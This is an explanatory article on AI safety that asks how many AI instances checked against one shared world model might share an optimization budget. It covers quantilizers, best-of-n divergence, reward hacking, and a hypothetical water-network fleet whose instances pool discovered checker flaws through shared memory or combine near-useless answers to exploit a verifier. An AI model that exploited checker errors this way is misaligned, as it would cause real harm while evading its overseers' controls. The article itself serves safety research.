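# Sharing one optimization budget across many AI instances checked against the same model

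## What is an optimization budget, and why might many instances have to share one?

An optimization budget is a cap on how hard an AI system may search for a plan that scores well. It goes with AI safety proposals that let a system carry out a plan only after it passes a test against a model of the world. Any such model contains errors, and a hard enough search tends to find them, so designers have reason to limit the search as well as improve the model. Theorists worked out the two standard limits for a single system making a single choice. But one AI system can run as many copies at once, called instances, each with its own task. If a thousand instances test their plans against the same model, its errors are exposed to a thousand searches even when each instance stays within its own limit, so the instances might have to share one budget.

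### Checking a plan before acting on it

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the arrangement into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, which may be a proof or a probability bound, that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

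The AI system proposes a plan, such as tomorrow's pump and valve settings for a town's water supply. The world model predicts what would happen, and the verifier checks that prediction against the specification. Only plans that pass are carried out. The planner can work in any way, even as an opaque neural network, because the assurance comes from the check. Dalrymple and colleagues list water supply among the critical infrastructure that such systems could help secure.

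The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, called the checking model here when it is used to test plans. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for T steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 90 percent. They also suggest monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup controller ready to take over.

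The weak point of the sum is ε, because an error rate measured on ordinary plans may not hold for the unusual plans that a planner finds by searching. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the safety specification. Under Goodhart's law, they explain, a stand-in for harm can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the stand-in. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system plans well. The same reasoning applies to the checking model.

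### Why a high score attracts errors

Suppose the checking model also gives each plan a score, which equals the plan's real worth plus the model's error. A plan can reach the top of the ranking because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour. Large favourable errors may be very rare among ordinary plans, but they are more common near the top because they raise a plan's rank. The worst of these errors produce faulty passes, which are plans that the checking model approves although they would do harm in the real world.

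Exploitation of a checking model, as meant here, can be accidental or deliberate. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that just keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to make a rare error common.

Wahi works through a small exact example with five possible outputs. The scorer gives its highest score to an output that appears once in 200 ordinary draws and has a true value of only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary draw is worth 0.31 on average. If you draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, its true value rises to about 0.68 at eight draws, then falls towards 0.1 as the number of draws grows. Between eight and sixteen draws, the average score rises from 0.78 to 0.85 while the true value falls to 0.63, so someone who saw only the scores would think the extra draws had helped.

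Real systems show the same pattern, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking, where a system does well on a flawed measure without doing the task well. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, first rises and then falls as the system picks from more candidate answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is closer to checking before acting, because it studies robot control with a verifier that simulates candidate actions before the robot takes one. With a perfect verifier, more candidates meant more tasks completed safely. When the researchers put controlled errors into the simulation, more candidates widened the gap between predicted and real reward, and could wipe out the gains while safety violations increased. Filtering out actions the verifier marked as unsafe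 did not prevent this, because the unsafe actions selected were increasingly ones it had marked as safe. Selection therefore produced faulty passes, though the study used a single selection process rather than a fleet.

Errors in the checking model do not always make selection harmful. The harm depends on whether the errors are concentrated among the plans the search favors. Wahi points out that if the model overrates every plan by the same amount, its ranking is still perfect and no amount of selection does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that picking the best of many samples leads to reward hacking when the number of samples is large, but according to Wahi, it also identifies conditions under which more selection keeps helping.

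There are also remedies other than limiting the search. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a method that lowers the scores of candidates that look unlike typical ones, and reports that accuracy keeps improving with more samples. In the robot experiments, two softer selection methods reduced the failure in some conditions, but neither worked across all the verifier errors the researchers tried. There would be little need for a budget if one method worked against every kind of error. A cap on selection is cruder, but it can be applied without knowing what the errors look like.

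### Two ways to limit selection

Both standard limits start from a base distribution, which is the spread of plans the system would propose without selecting for a high score. This distribution might come from records of what human operators do. The limits restrict how far selection can move the choice away from the base distribution.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the older proposal in AI safety. A q-quantilizer picks a plan at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution instead of taking the best one. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was a research fellow, explains that a 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed to have at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

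The proof takes three lines. Write p(a) for the probability of plan a under the base distribution. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and scales up what is left so that the probabilities again sum to one, which means that a surviving plan has probability p(a)/q and a discarded plan has none. (A plan that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, a property that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, the harm that the score leaves out. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all plans:

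Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability for plan a. Nothing in this depends on what the cost function is, so the bound holds even if an adversary places the harms. It does require that no cost be negative. If some plans carry hidden benefits, these can offset the hidden harms in the base distribution's average, and a quantilizer that happens to drop the benefits and keep the harms can then do far worse than 1/q times that average. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears altogether when hidden benefits have no upper limit.

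The guarantee also depends on how harmful the base distribution is. A limit of a hundred times its harm may be tolerable if that harm is negligible, but not if it is moderate.

There is little practical evidence on quantilizers. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design to build. Carey built small ones for two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a flawed objective. In all three, a system trained to maximize the objective gamed it, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in only one task, a hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and that was not the task where the theory predicted the largest benefit. Carey adds that another group independently arrived at the same method while planning with a learned world model, which is very nearly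 the use considered here.

Best-of-n is the more common method. The system draws n candidates from the base distribution, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The usual measure of its optimization is the KL divergence from the base distribution, in nats. Selection multiplies each plan's probability by some factor, and the KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that factor over the plans selection picks.

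For best-of-n the calculation is short. Rank every plan by its percentile u, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n, so selection multiplies the likelihood of a plan at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of that is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Under best-of-n the average of ln u is −1/n, and the divergence is therefore

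ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. The total grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so drawing 256 samples, sixteen times as many, gives only 4.55 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which earlier work treated as exact, is an upper bound. The gap can be wide when there are few possible outcomes. With two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however many draws the system makes. The formula is nearly exact when every outcome is rare. If no plan has a probability above 1 in 100,000, Beirami and colleagues' bound puts the true divergence for n = 16 within 0.005 nats of the formula.

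Nats are a convenient unit for a budget, but a poor measure of harm. Wahi shows that if the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, a divergence of d nats can raise its average overestimate by at most M√(d/2). At 1.84 nats, this bound is 0.96M, which rules out almost nothing. Wahi also constructs two sets of choices in which the set farther from the base distribution, at 0.280 nats against 0.013, offers less room for exploitation. Distance measures how far selection has moved the choice, but even a small shift can favor a choice the scorer overestimates.

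The quantilizer's argument gives a more useful guarantee for best-of-n. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. So best-of-16 makes no plan more than 16 times as likely, and its expected harm is at most 16 times that of the base distribution, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/16. The two methods differ when measured in nats, where the quantilizer uses ln 16, or 2.77. Anyone adding up budgets across instances therefore has to choose whether to count the multiplier or the nats.

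### One thousand water networks

In a hypothetical case, one thousand instances of an AI system each plan how to run one town's water network. In each round, an instance samples 16 candidate schedules for pumps and valves, submits them all to a checking model that all thousand instances share, and carries out the schedule with the highest score.

Suppose the model's flaw is that it leaves out the pressure surge that a fast-closing valve sends down a pipe. Some schedules then look excellent in the model, with low pumping costs and steady pressure, but would burst a main in reality. The model wrongly passes one in 100,000 ordinary candidates this way and always gives it a top score, so that schedule beats every sound one in its batch.

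For a single instance, the chance that its 16 candidates include at least one faulty pass is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^16, or about 0.00016, which is one round in 6,250. At one round a day, a main would burst about every 17 years. This rate is 16 times that of an unselected plan, which is the ceiling for n = 16. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 would do no better, because all the faulty passes are in its top sixteenth. An engineer might reasonably find this risk acceptable for a town with good monitoring and approve n = 16.

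That approval doesn't account for the other 999 instances. Together, the 1,000 instances submit 16,000 candidates a round and should produce a winning faulty pass about once a week. Each per-instance limit is set as if its instance were the only one, but the errors come from the checking model that all the instances use. A global budget instead sets a single cap on the selection done by all instances that share a checking model.

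A fair objection to sharing a budget is that no town's own risk goes up when other towns use the same system, and a thousand towns get a thousand times the benefit. If each burst main affects only its own town and nothing passes between the instances, the per-instance limit may be right, and a weekly failure may be acceptable for such a large service. The objection no longer holds if the public will tolerate only a few failures in total, if several failures at once do more damage than the same number spread out, or if one instance finding an error in the model makes another such find more likely. How much of this applies depends on how the instances are related.

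If the AI instances are kept apart, with no messages or shared memory, each one samples independently from the same base distribution, so adding instances increases the number of samples.

The instances may instead pool what they learn about the checking model. Once one instance has found that schedules with fast-closing valves score well, it can tell the others. Each still draws only 16 candidates, but the others' candidates no longer come from the base distribution that their limits assume. Wahi similarly observes that when a single system revises its own instructions over time, a limit on each revision does not limit the total change, since many small accepted changes can add up. Shared memory can likewise carry an exploit from one best-of-n choice to the next, which cannot happen when each choice is made in isolation.

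The instances may instead belong to different parties. Several hundred water companies could license one checking model from the same supplier and run their planners on their own machines. Each company can count its own draws but cannot see the total. A company that wants better schedules also has a reason to draw more than it reports.

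## How do the limits on separate instances add up?

Even if the thousand water planners work in isolation, how their limits add up depends on how people use the plans. If every town carries out its own schedule, the expected harms and the nats both add up. If the operator uses only the best schedule that any instance found, the fleet works like one system that searched much harder. If serious harm begins only when several towns fail on the same day, the risk can grow far faster than you would expect from any one instance's limit.

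### When every town carries out its plan

The expected number of burst mains is the sum of the towns' individual chances, whether or not the failures are connected. At 0.016 percent for each instance, the sum is 0.16 per round. Since each instance's expected harm is at most 16 times what it would be without selection, the same limit applies to the fleet's total.

A round has no bursts only if none of the fleet's 16,000 candidates is a faulty pass. The probability of that is (1 − 0.00001)^16,000, or about 85 percent, so the chance of at least one burst is about 15 percent per round. Over 30 rounds, it rises to about 99 percent.

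Candidates add up across rounds just as they do across instances. The fleet submits 480,000 candidates in 30 rounds, and a single instance would submit the same number in 30,000 rounds. A global budget therefore has to cover a stated period, because a cap on each round does not limit the yearly total.

If the operator caps the fleet's risk at 1 percent a round, N can be at most about 1,005, from solving (1 − 0.00001)^N = 0.99. That allows only one candidate per instance, which leaves nothing to select from. To keep best-of-16 in every town at the same risk, engineers would have to improve the checking model until it wrongly passed only one candidate in about 1.6 million, a sixteenth of the present rate.

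Nats add too, as long as the instances choose independently. *MA-FPPO* (2026), a paper on training groups of AI agents by trial and error, includes a short proof. The probability of a combination of independent choices is the product of the separate probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A thousand instances at 1.835 nats each therefore come to about 1,835 nats. The proof also covers agents that run on the same neural network, as copies do, provided each makes its own random choice given what it has seen.

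The figure of 1,835 nats is a poor guide to the number of burst mains, which has gone up only sixteenfold. It describes one particular combination of a thousand schedules, which selection makes vastly more likely. A cap on total nats would also let one instance search very hard. Using 20 of the 1,835 nats, that instance could pick the best of about 1.3 billion candidates, and would almost certainly end up with a faulty pass.

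The average error rate can hide which towns are at risk. A fleet-wide average of one faulty pass in 100,000 candidates could come entirely from a single town where the model wrongly passes one candidate in 100. That town would have a 15 percent chance of a burst main in each round, and the other 999 would have none. The fleet's total risk would be hardly different than if the errors were spread evenly, but the approval of n = 16 for "a town" would have been wrong for the only town at risk.

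Errors cluster like this in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined eight language models acting as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Models that produce answers also tend to struggle with the same problems. On another set of mathematics problems, two different models' success rates on each problem had a correlation of 0.80. An operator who wants to know the risk to each town therefore needs error rates for different kinds of town, and replacing one checking model with several may help less than the number of models suggests.

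### When the operator uses only the best plan

Suppose instead that the thousand instances all work on one network, and the operator carries out only the highest-scoring schedule. That schedule is the best of all 16,000 candidates, so by the best-of-n formula its divergence is ln 16,000 − 15,999/16,000, or about 8.7 nats.

That 8.7 nats is far below 1,835, but all of it applies to one decision. The chosen schedule has a 15 percent chance of being a faulty pass, against 1 in 100,000 for an unselected one. If only one town uses it, the chance of a burst is the same 15 percent that the whole fleet faced before. But an operator might use it as a template for all thousand towns. If the flaw affects them all alike, the expected number of burst mains rises from 0.16 a round to about 148. Ranking the two arrangements by total nats would then make the riskier one look safer.

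How quickly a larger pool becomes dangerous depends on how common large errors are. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a bound on how far the winning score overstates the winner's true quality. The bound applies when errors have thin tails, meaning that large errors are rare in roughly the way they are under a bell curve. With K candidates, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v ln K) plus a constant, where v measures the spread of the errors. Going from 16 candidates to 16,000 raises √(2 ln K) from 2.35 to 4.40, so searching a thousand times as many candidates less than doubles the bound.

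The water example behaves differently because its error is rare and large. At 16 candidates, the expected overstatement from that error is 0.016 percent of the error's size. At 16,000 it is 15 percent, more than 900 times as much. The bound still holds because v has to be big enough to cover the rare error, but the overstatement can grow much faster than the bound does. An operator would need to know that the checking model has no such errors before relying on the logarithm, and they are hard to find by ordinary testing.

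In Iyengar's analysis, a system keeps the top-scoring candidate from a pool. As the pool grows, the system's chance of keeping a correct candidate approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores. That share could be close to one for a good checker. In the water example it is zero, because the faulty passes outscore every sound schedule. With a pool of a million candidates, the system would keep a faulty pass more than 99.99 percent of the time.

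### When harm needs several failures at once

Some harms start only past a threshold. Suppose a region's repair crews can deal with two burst mains in a day, but a third leaves people without water for a week. The harm then depends on whether three or more mains burst in the same round. The table gives the chance of this across the thousand towns at different per-instance limits, still assuming one faulty pass per 100,000 candidates.

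| Candidates per instance | Nats per instance | Chance of a burst in one given town | Chance of at least one burst in the fleet | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 1 in 6 million |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.004% | 3.9% | 1 in 97,000 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.016% | 15% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.064% | 47% | 1 in 37 |

Moving from one candidate to 16 makes a burst in a given town 16 times as likely. It makes three bursts about 3,700 times as likely, because the probability that three particular towns all fail rises by a factor of up to 16 × 16 × 16. Going back from 16 candidates to 4 cuts the chance of any burst to about a quarter and the chance of three to less than a fiftieth.

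If failures are more common to begin with, a per-instance guarantee can leave the group almost certain to cause harm. If 1,000 instances each have a 0.001 chance of failure with no selection, one fails per round on average, and the chance of three or more failures is 8 percent. If each instance is a 0.1-quantilizer, its chance of failure can rise to ten times the base chance, or 0.01. At that ceiling, the expected number of failures is ten and the chance of three or more is 99.7 percent, even though every instance has kept to its guarantee. This is the worst case for independent choices, since an instance reaches the ceiling only if all its failing plans lie in the top-scoring tenth.

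Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this kind of problem catastrophic threshold failure. In his model, each agent controls one quantity and sees only that one. The agents share a goal, and they do better on it as the sum of their quantities rises, up to a threshold T. Beyond T, the sum counts against them. Even agents that want to cooperate have no obvious way to stop in time, because none of them sees the total. Manheim's example is overfishing, where each group watches its local stock while the fish population across all regions nears collapse.

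He also discusses quantilizers, which he thinks can help prevent accidental overoptimization but are not an effective defense against systemic failures caused by interaction between agents. His argument rests on small models and examples from other fields, with no measurements of AI systems, so it shows that such failures are possible but not how often to expect them. The binomial arithmetic above is more specific and doesn't require the agents to interact. It only requires the effects of their failures to combine, as they do when several failures need the same repair crews.

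An older proposal, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015), uses the gap between separate and joint effects to do good. It aims to make powerful AI systems safe by penalizing any large effect on the world. Each system would maximize u − μR, where u is its task, R measures how different the world is from one in which the system was never switched on, and μ is the penalty's weight. Such a system would not deflect an asteroid, because that would change the world a great deal.

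The proposed workaround uses two AI systems, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. The designers have Alice judge her impact as if Bob were switched off. The laser would then miss without Bob's coordinate, so giving the correct horizontal one would change almost nothing. Bob reasons in the same way about Alice. Both give correct coordinates and each stays within its own limit, but together they deflect the asteroid.

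Armstrong and Levinstein intended this joint effect, but the same structure could produce a harmful one. They acknowledge in their list of known issues that a series of low-impact systems might have a large impact together. They propose making each system indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they describe as a patch for one problem rather than a proof that no others remain. Indifference stops a system from deliberately using the others to get round its limit. But it can't stop effects from combining by accident, and an indifferent Alice takes no account of Bob's effect on the total.

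Their limits apply to effects in the world, whereas quantilizers and best-of-n limit the choice of plan. But in both cases, checking one system with all the others held fixed or switched off can miss an effect that exists only when several act.

### When the instances' choices depend on one another

The threshold figures and the sum of nats both depend on the instances making their random choices independently. If the choices are linked, the joint divergence includes an extra amount that doesn't appear in any single instance's record.

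Write P for the joint probability of the choices x₁ to x_k made by k instances, Pᵢ for the probability of instance i's choice taken alone, and Bᵢ for its base distribution. With no selection the instances would choose independently, so the base probability of the whole combination is the product of the Bᵢ. Now multiply and divide by the product of the Pᵢ, and take logarithms:

ln [P / ΠBᵢ] = ln [P / ΠPᵢ] + Σ ln [Pᵢ / Bᵢ].

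Averaging both sides over the choices the instances actually make gives

joint KL = total correlation + sum of the instances' own KLs.

Total correlation is the divergence between the instances' joint distribution and the one they would have if each kept its own distribution of choices but chose independently. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the information, in nats, saved by encoding all the choices together instead of one at a time. Cook (2025), in *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, proves the identity for instances that share one base distribution, and the steps above also work when the base distributions differ. Total correlation is zero when the choices are independent and otherwise positive, so the joint divergence is at least the sum of the instances' separate divergences.

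The sum of the instances' separate divergences can be far below their joint divergence. Suppose 1,000 instances each choose among 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. Before each round, they all receive the same random number between 1 and 1,000, perhaps because they started from the same random seed, and each carries out the plan with that number. Each instance picks every plan with probability 1/1,000, so its divergence is zero, and so is the sum over the fleet. But the instances always choose the same plan as each other, so only 1,000 combinations of plans are possible, each with probability 1/1,000. If the instances chose independently, each of those combinations would have probability (1/1,000)^1,000. The joint divergence is therefore 999 × ln 1,000, or about 6,900 nats.

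Suppose that one of the thousand plans is a faulty pass. The expected number of failures is one per round with or without the shared number. If the instances choose independently, failures usually come one or two at a time, and ten or more happen in the same round about once in ten million rounds. With the shared number, every instance fails at once in one round out of 1,000, and none fail in the other 999. Whether that is worse depends on how many failures it takes to cause harm. Sharing the number cuts the chance of a harm that needs three failures from 8 percent to 0.1 percent, but it raises the chance of a harm that needs ten about ten thousandfold.

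Links between instances can also protect against simultaneous failures, but they still raise the joint divergence. Cook tested his identity on draws without replacement, where each item drawn makes another of the same kind less likely. With three draws from a set of six, two items of each of three kinds, every kind has an equal chance on every draw, yet the three draws together diverge from independent draws by 0.248 bits, or 0.17 nats. An operator could similarly hand out the thousand plans at random, one to each instance. Exactly one instance would then fail per round, and three could never fail together. The joint divergence would be about 996 nats, so if the budget were counted in joint nats, this safety measure would use up a large amount of it.

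A cap on the joint divergence is still useful because it limits how much selection can raise the probability of any joint event, including events that nobody thought to list. Let a harmful event have probability b when all instances follow their base behavior, and let the joint divergence be at most D nats. Sorting all outcomes into "harm" and "no harm" cannot increase the divergence, so selection can raise the probability of harm to at most (D + ln 2)/ln(1/b), however the instances coordinate. But even a strict cap gives a weak guarantee. Three bursts in a round have a base probability of about 1 in 6 million, and a cap of one nat for the whole fleet guarantees only that selection cannot raise it above 11 percent. One nat is only enough for five instances to choose between two candidates each.

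Failures can be connected even when the instances choose independently. Suppose the checking model's flaw matters only in a hard frost, which comes one day in a thousand, and that on such a day the model wrongly passes one candidate in 100 in every town. The average rate is again 1 in 100,000. If the towns all have the same weather, no mains burst on 999 days, and about 149 burst on the day of the frost. The instances still choose independently every day, so the total correlation between their choices is zero, and each instance's own divergence is the usual 1.84 nats. No count of nats would distinguish this fleet from one whose failures are spread evenly over the year. To tell them apart, a budget holder would have to know how the model's errors depend on conditions that the towns share.

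### Repeated attempts against real checkers

Researchers have not run the fleet experiment, but they have tested many attempts against one imperfect checker. Their results are relevant to an assumption in all the calculations so far, that the 16,000th candidate is no more suspect than the first.

For a single task, the assumption is sound. Iyengar's formula covers a system that draws N candidates and submits one at random from those the checker accepts. If a is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

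(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It does not depend on the number of attempts, N, so making more attempts leaves an accepted candidate as trustworthy as before. The second factor is the chance that anything is accepted, which rises with N.

Across many tasks, however, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can grow with the number of attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this when language models wrote at least 200 solutions to each problem in a standard set of programming exercises. The checker was the tests that came with each exercise, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs were wrong. The growth surprised the researchers at first, because each attempt is independent of the last. It happened because the models solved the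 easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts went to the hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that the tests accepted. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. At high enough penalties, the best number was zero. The effect varied a good deal between models. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for one large Llama model and only gradually for some others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

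A more recent paper, *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), measured the rise by having human experts re-mark answers that an automatic checker had accepted. It grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before the checker accepted an answer, and the experts re-marked a random sample of the accepted answers. They found that 28 percent were wrong where two attempts were enough, 35 percent at three or four attempts, and 49 percent at five to eight. Two language models that also re-marked answers found the same upward trend but far fewer errors, with only 24 and 13 percent marked wrong at five to eight attempts. An operator who relied on such models to audit the checker would badly underestimate how many wrong answers it accepts.

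Rao and colleagues also explain the trend with a short calculation. Suppose the checker accepts 5 percent of wrong answers. If half of all attempts at a problem pass, about 5 percent of the passing answers are wrong. That share rises to 37 percent when one attempt in eight passes, and to 79 percent when one in sixteen does, because the pass rate is then close to the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers.

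For the water fleet, this suggests that if every instance draws exactly 16 candidates, the difficult towns, where sound schedules are rare, will contribute more than their share of faulty passes. If instances may keep drawing until a candidate passes, those towns will also use up most of the candidates, and the average error rate measured on ordinary towns will understate the danger. The findings apply only partly to the fleet, because both studies used a single model working alone on programs and mathematics problems with clear right answers, and neither tested a model of the physical world.

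When a fleet searches for new things, invalid results can also make up a growing share of its new acceptances. *NOVA* (2026) analyzes AI systems that propose discoveries and keep those a checker accepts. A genuine discovery counts only once, so the supply of new ones shrinks, while the checker goes on accepting invalid ones at the same rate. Suppose the checker accepts every genuine candidate and 1 percent of invalid ones, and nine candidates in ten are invalid. If one candidate in ten is a new discovery, about 8 percent of the new acceptances are invalid. Once only one in 200 is a new discovery, the invalid share is 64 percent. This would affect instances looking for new drugs or software flaws, but not those producing water schedules, because a good schedule remains useful when another town already has one.

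Existing checkers are also much less accurate than the one in the water example. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects published error rates for models that mark answers. One specialized model accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers in a test with deliberately corrupted solutions, but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. A general language model used as a checker accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers on MATH-500. The water example counts faulty passes as a share of all candidates, not just the faulty ones, so even the 2 percent checker would match its rate of 1 in 100,000 only if at most one ordinary schedule in 2,000 was harmful.

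Small trials are unlikely to reveal any of this. Iyengar analyzes a system that submits a random candidate from those the checker accepts out of N. The proof shows that false acceptances change the system's success rate by at most N times the rate at which they occur. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the change is at most 0.016 percentage points for 16 candidates but could be as much as 16 points for 16,000. An engineer who tested one town's planner for a year would almost certainly see the checking model make no mistakes.

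## What changes when instances pool what they learn about the checking model?

When the thousand water planners work alone, each learns only from its own 16 candidates. Pooling what they learn can raise the risk in two ways. In copying, one instance finds a flawed plan that the checking model passes, and the others use it too. In inference, the instances combine many answers, each almost useless by itself, to work out what the checking model overrates. They can then produce plans that no instance has drawn before.

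### Copying a faulty pass

Suppose one instance draws a schedule with a fast-closing valve and saves it to a shared memory as a top scorer. The other instances read the memory and adapt the schedule to their own towns. If the flaw affects every town alike, the expected number of faulty schedules rises from 0.16 a round to as many as 1,000.

With 16,000 candidates a round, the fleet needs about seven rounds on average to find its first faulty schedule that passes the check, compared with 6,250 for a single instance. Over 30 rounds, isolated instances would carry out about five faulty schedules. If instances copied the first find from the next round onwards, they would carry out about 23,000, unless someone noticed the damage and stopped them. Cutting each instance's limit from 16 candidates to 4 would delay the first find to about round 25 but would not prevent the copying.

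Copying also undermines the best argument for separate limits, because a town's risk now rises when other towns use the same system. A town whose planner reads the shared memory can expect a burst main soon after any of the thousand instances finds the flaw, rather than about once every 17 years.

Each instance can stay within its limit while this happens. Suppose the shared tip is vague, so that only one candidate in ten now has the flaw. An instance that draws 16 candidates ends up with a faulty pass with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81 percent. Drawing 16 candidates still multiplies the chance of a faulty pass by at most 16, but the tip has already made faulty passes 10,000 times as common among the candidates.

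An operator could detect the change by measuring every choice against the original base distribution. Grouping the plans into faulty passes and all others gives a minimum for the divergence:

0.81 ln(0.81/0.00001) + 0.19 ln(0.19/0.99999) ≈ 8.9 nats.

That is far above the 1.84 nats that best-of-16 uses. The operator would need a record of how likely the planner was to propose such schedules before it had access to the shared memory.

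Banning sharing would also have drawbacks, because the same memory can spread good schedules and warnings. If the first burst main is discovered the same day and every instance drops the schedule that caused it before the next round, sharing prevents further bursts. Copying does the most damage when many instances adopt a plan before its harm is noticed.

### Combining answers that are almost useless singly

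Inference is harder to see, and the best account of it comes from adaptive data analysis, the study of what goes wrong when people choose new questions to ask of a dataset based on earlier answers. Much of this work concerns a shared test set, a sample of n items with hidden labels. People submit models that predict the labels, and the organizer returns each model's score. Because the items are only a sample, a model's score can differ by chance from its accuracy on the wider population.

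If people choose all their models before seeing any scores, this chance error is easy to control. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. With k models, the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · e^(−2ε²n).

With a test set of 4,000 items, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the error is no more than 2.1 percentage points for one model, 3.5 for 400 and 4.7 for a million. This bound grows as the square root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of models and n is the number of test items, so even a very large number of queries adds little error.

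Error can grow much faster when people use earlier answers to choose later queries. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) compares the two rates. For k queries on a test set of size n, the error can grow as the square root of k/n if the queries are adaptive, compared with the square root of (log k)/n if they are fixed in advance.

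Blum and Hardt's boosting attack shows the effect of pooling. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and 400 participants, each allowed one submission. No participant knows anything about the problem, so each tosses a coin for every label.

A submission filled in by coin toss scores 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/4,000), or 0.79 percentage points. Among 400 such submissions, the highest score is typically about 2.97 standard deviations above the average, which is 50 + 2.97 × 0.79, or about 52.3 percent.

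Now the participants pool their guesses and scores. They reverse every guess that scored below half, swapping yes and no, so a guess that was 49.5 percent right becomes 50.5 percent right. Values on a bell curve lie an average of 0.80 standard deviations from the center, which is 0.63 percentage points here. After the reversals, the 400 guesses are therefore each right on about 50.63 percent of the labels, on average.

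Finally, they take a majority vote on each label. The expected number of correct votes is 400 × 0.5063, or 202.5, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 10. The majority is right when more than 200 votes are correct. Since 200 is a quarter of a standard deviation below the expected number, the combined submission would score about 60 percent. Its true accuracy is still 50 percent, because on a new item all 400 votes are random and their majority is unrelated to the right answer.

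The published version of the attack drops the guesses that score below half instead of reversing them. That leaves about 200 guesses and gives a score of about 57 percent. Feldman and colleagues raise the score to about 62 percent in this example by giving more weight to guesses with more extreme scores.

The gap between the best guess and the vote widens as more participants join.

| Random guesses pooled | Best single guess | Combined vote | True accuracy of either |
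|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 55% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 69% | 50% |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | 94% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt tested the attack in a simulation with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The combined submission's public score improved substantially, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to half. The simulation rounded scores to five decimal places, following the practice of Kaggle, which runs such competitions. Rounding did not stop the attack, because the scores differ by much more than the rounding.

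The attack works even when each participant can submit only once, the strictest per-person limit that still lets everyone take part. It also needs very little communication. As Feldman and colleagues point out, the queries are independent of one another, and only the final combination uses the answers. Someone monitoring the competition for adaptive queries would see 400 unrelated guesses, followed by one submission that scored 60 percent.

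### What safer ways of answering can achieve

The organizer can make pooling less rewarding by revealing less. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a method called Thresholdout for analysts who have their own training data. The method compares a submitted result's value on the training data with its value on the hidden test set. The analyst receives only a confirmation if the two values are close, or a number with random noise added if they differ.

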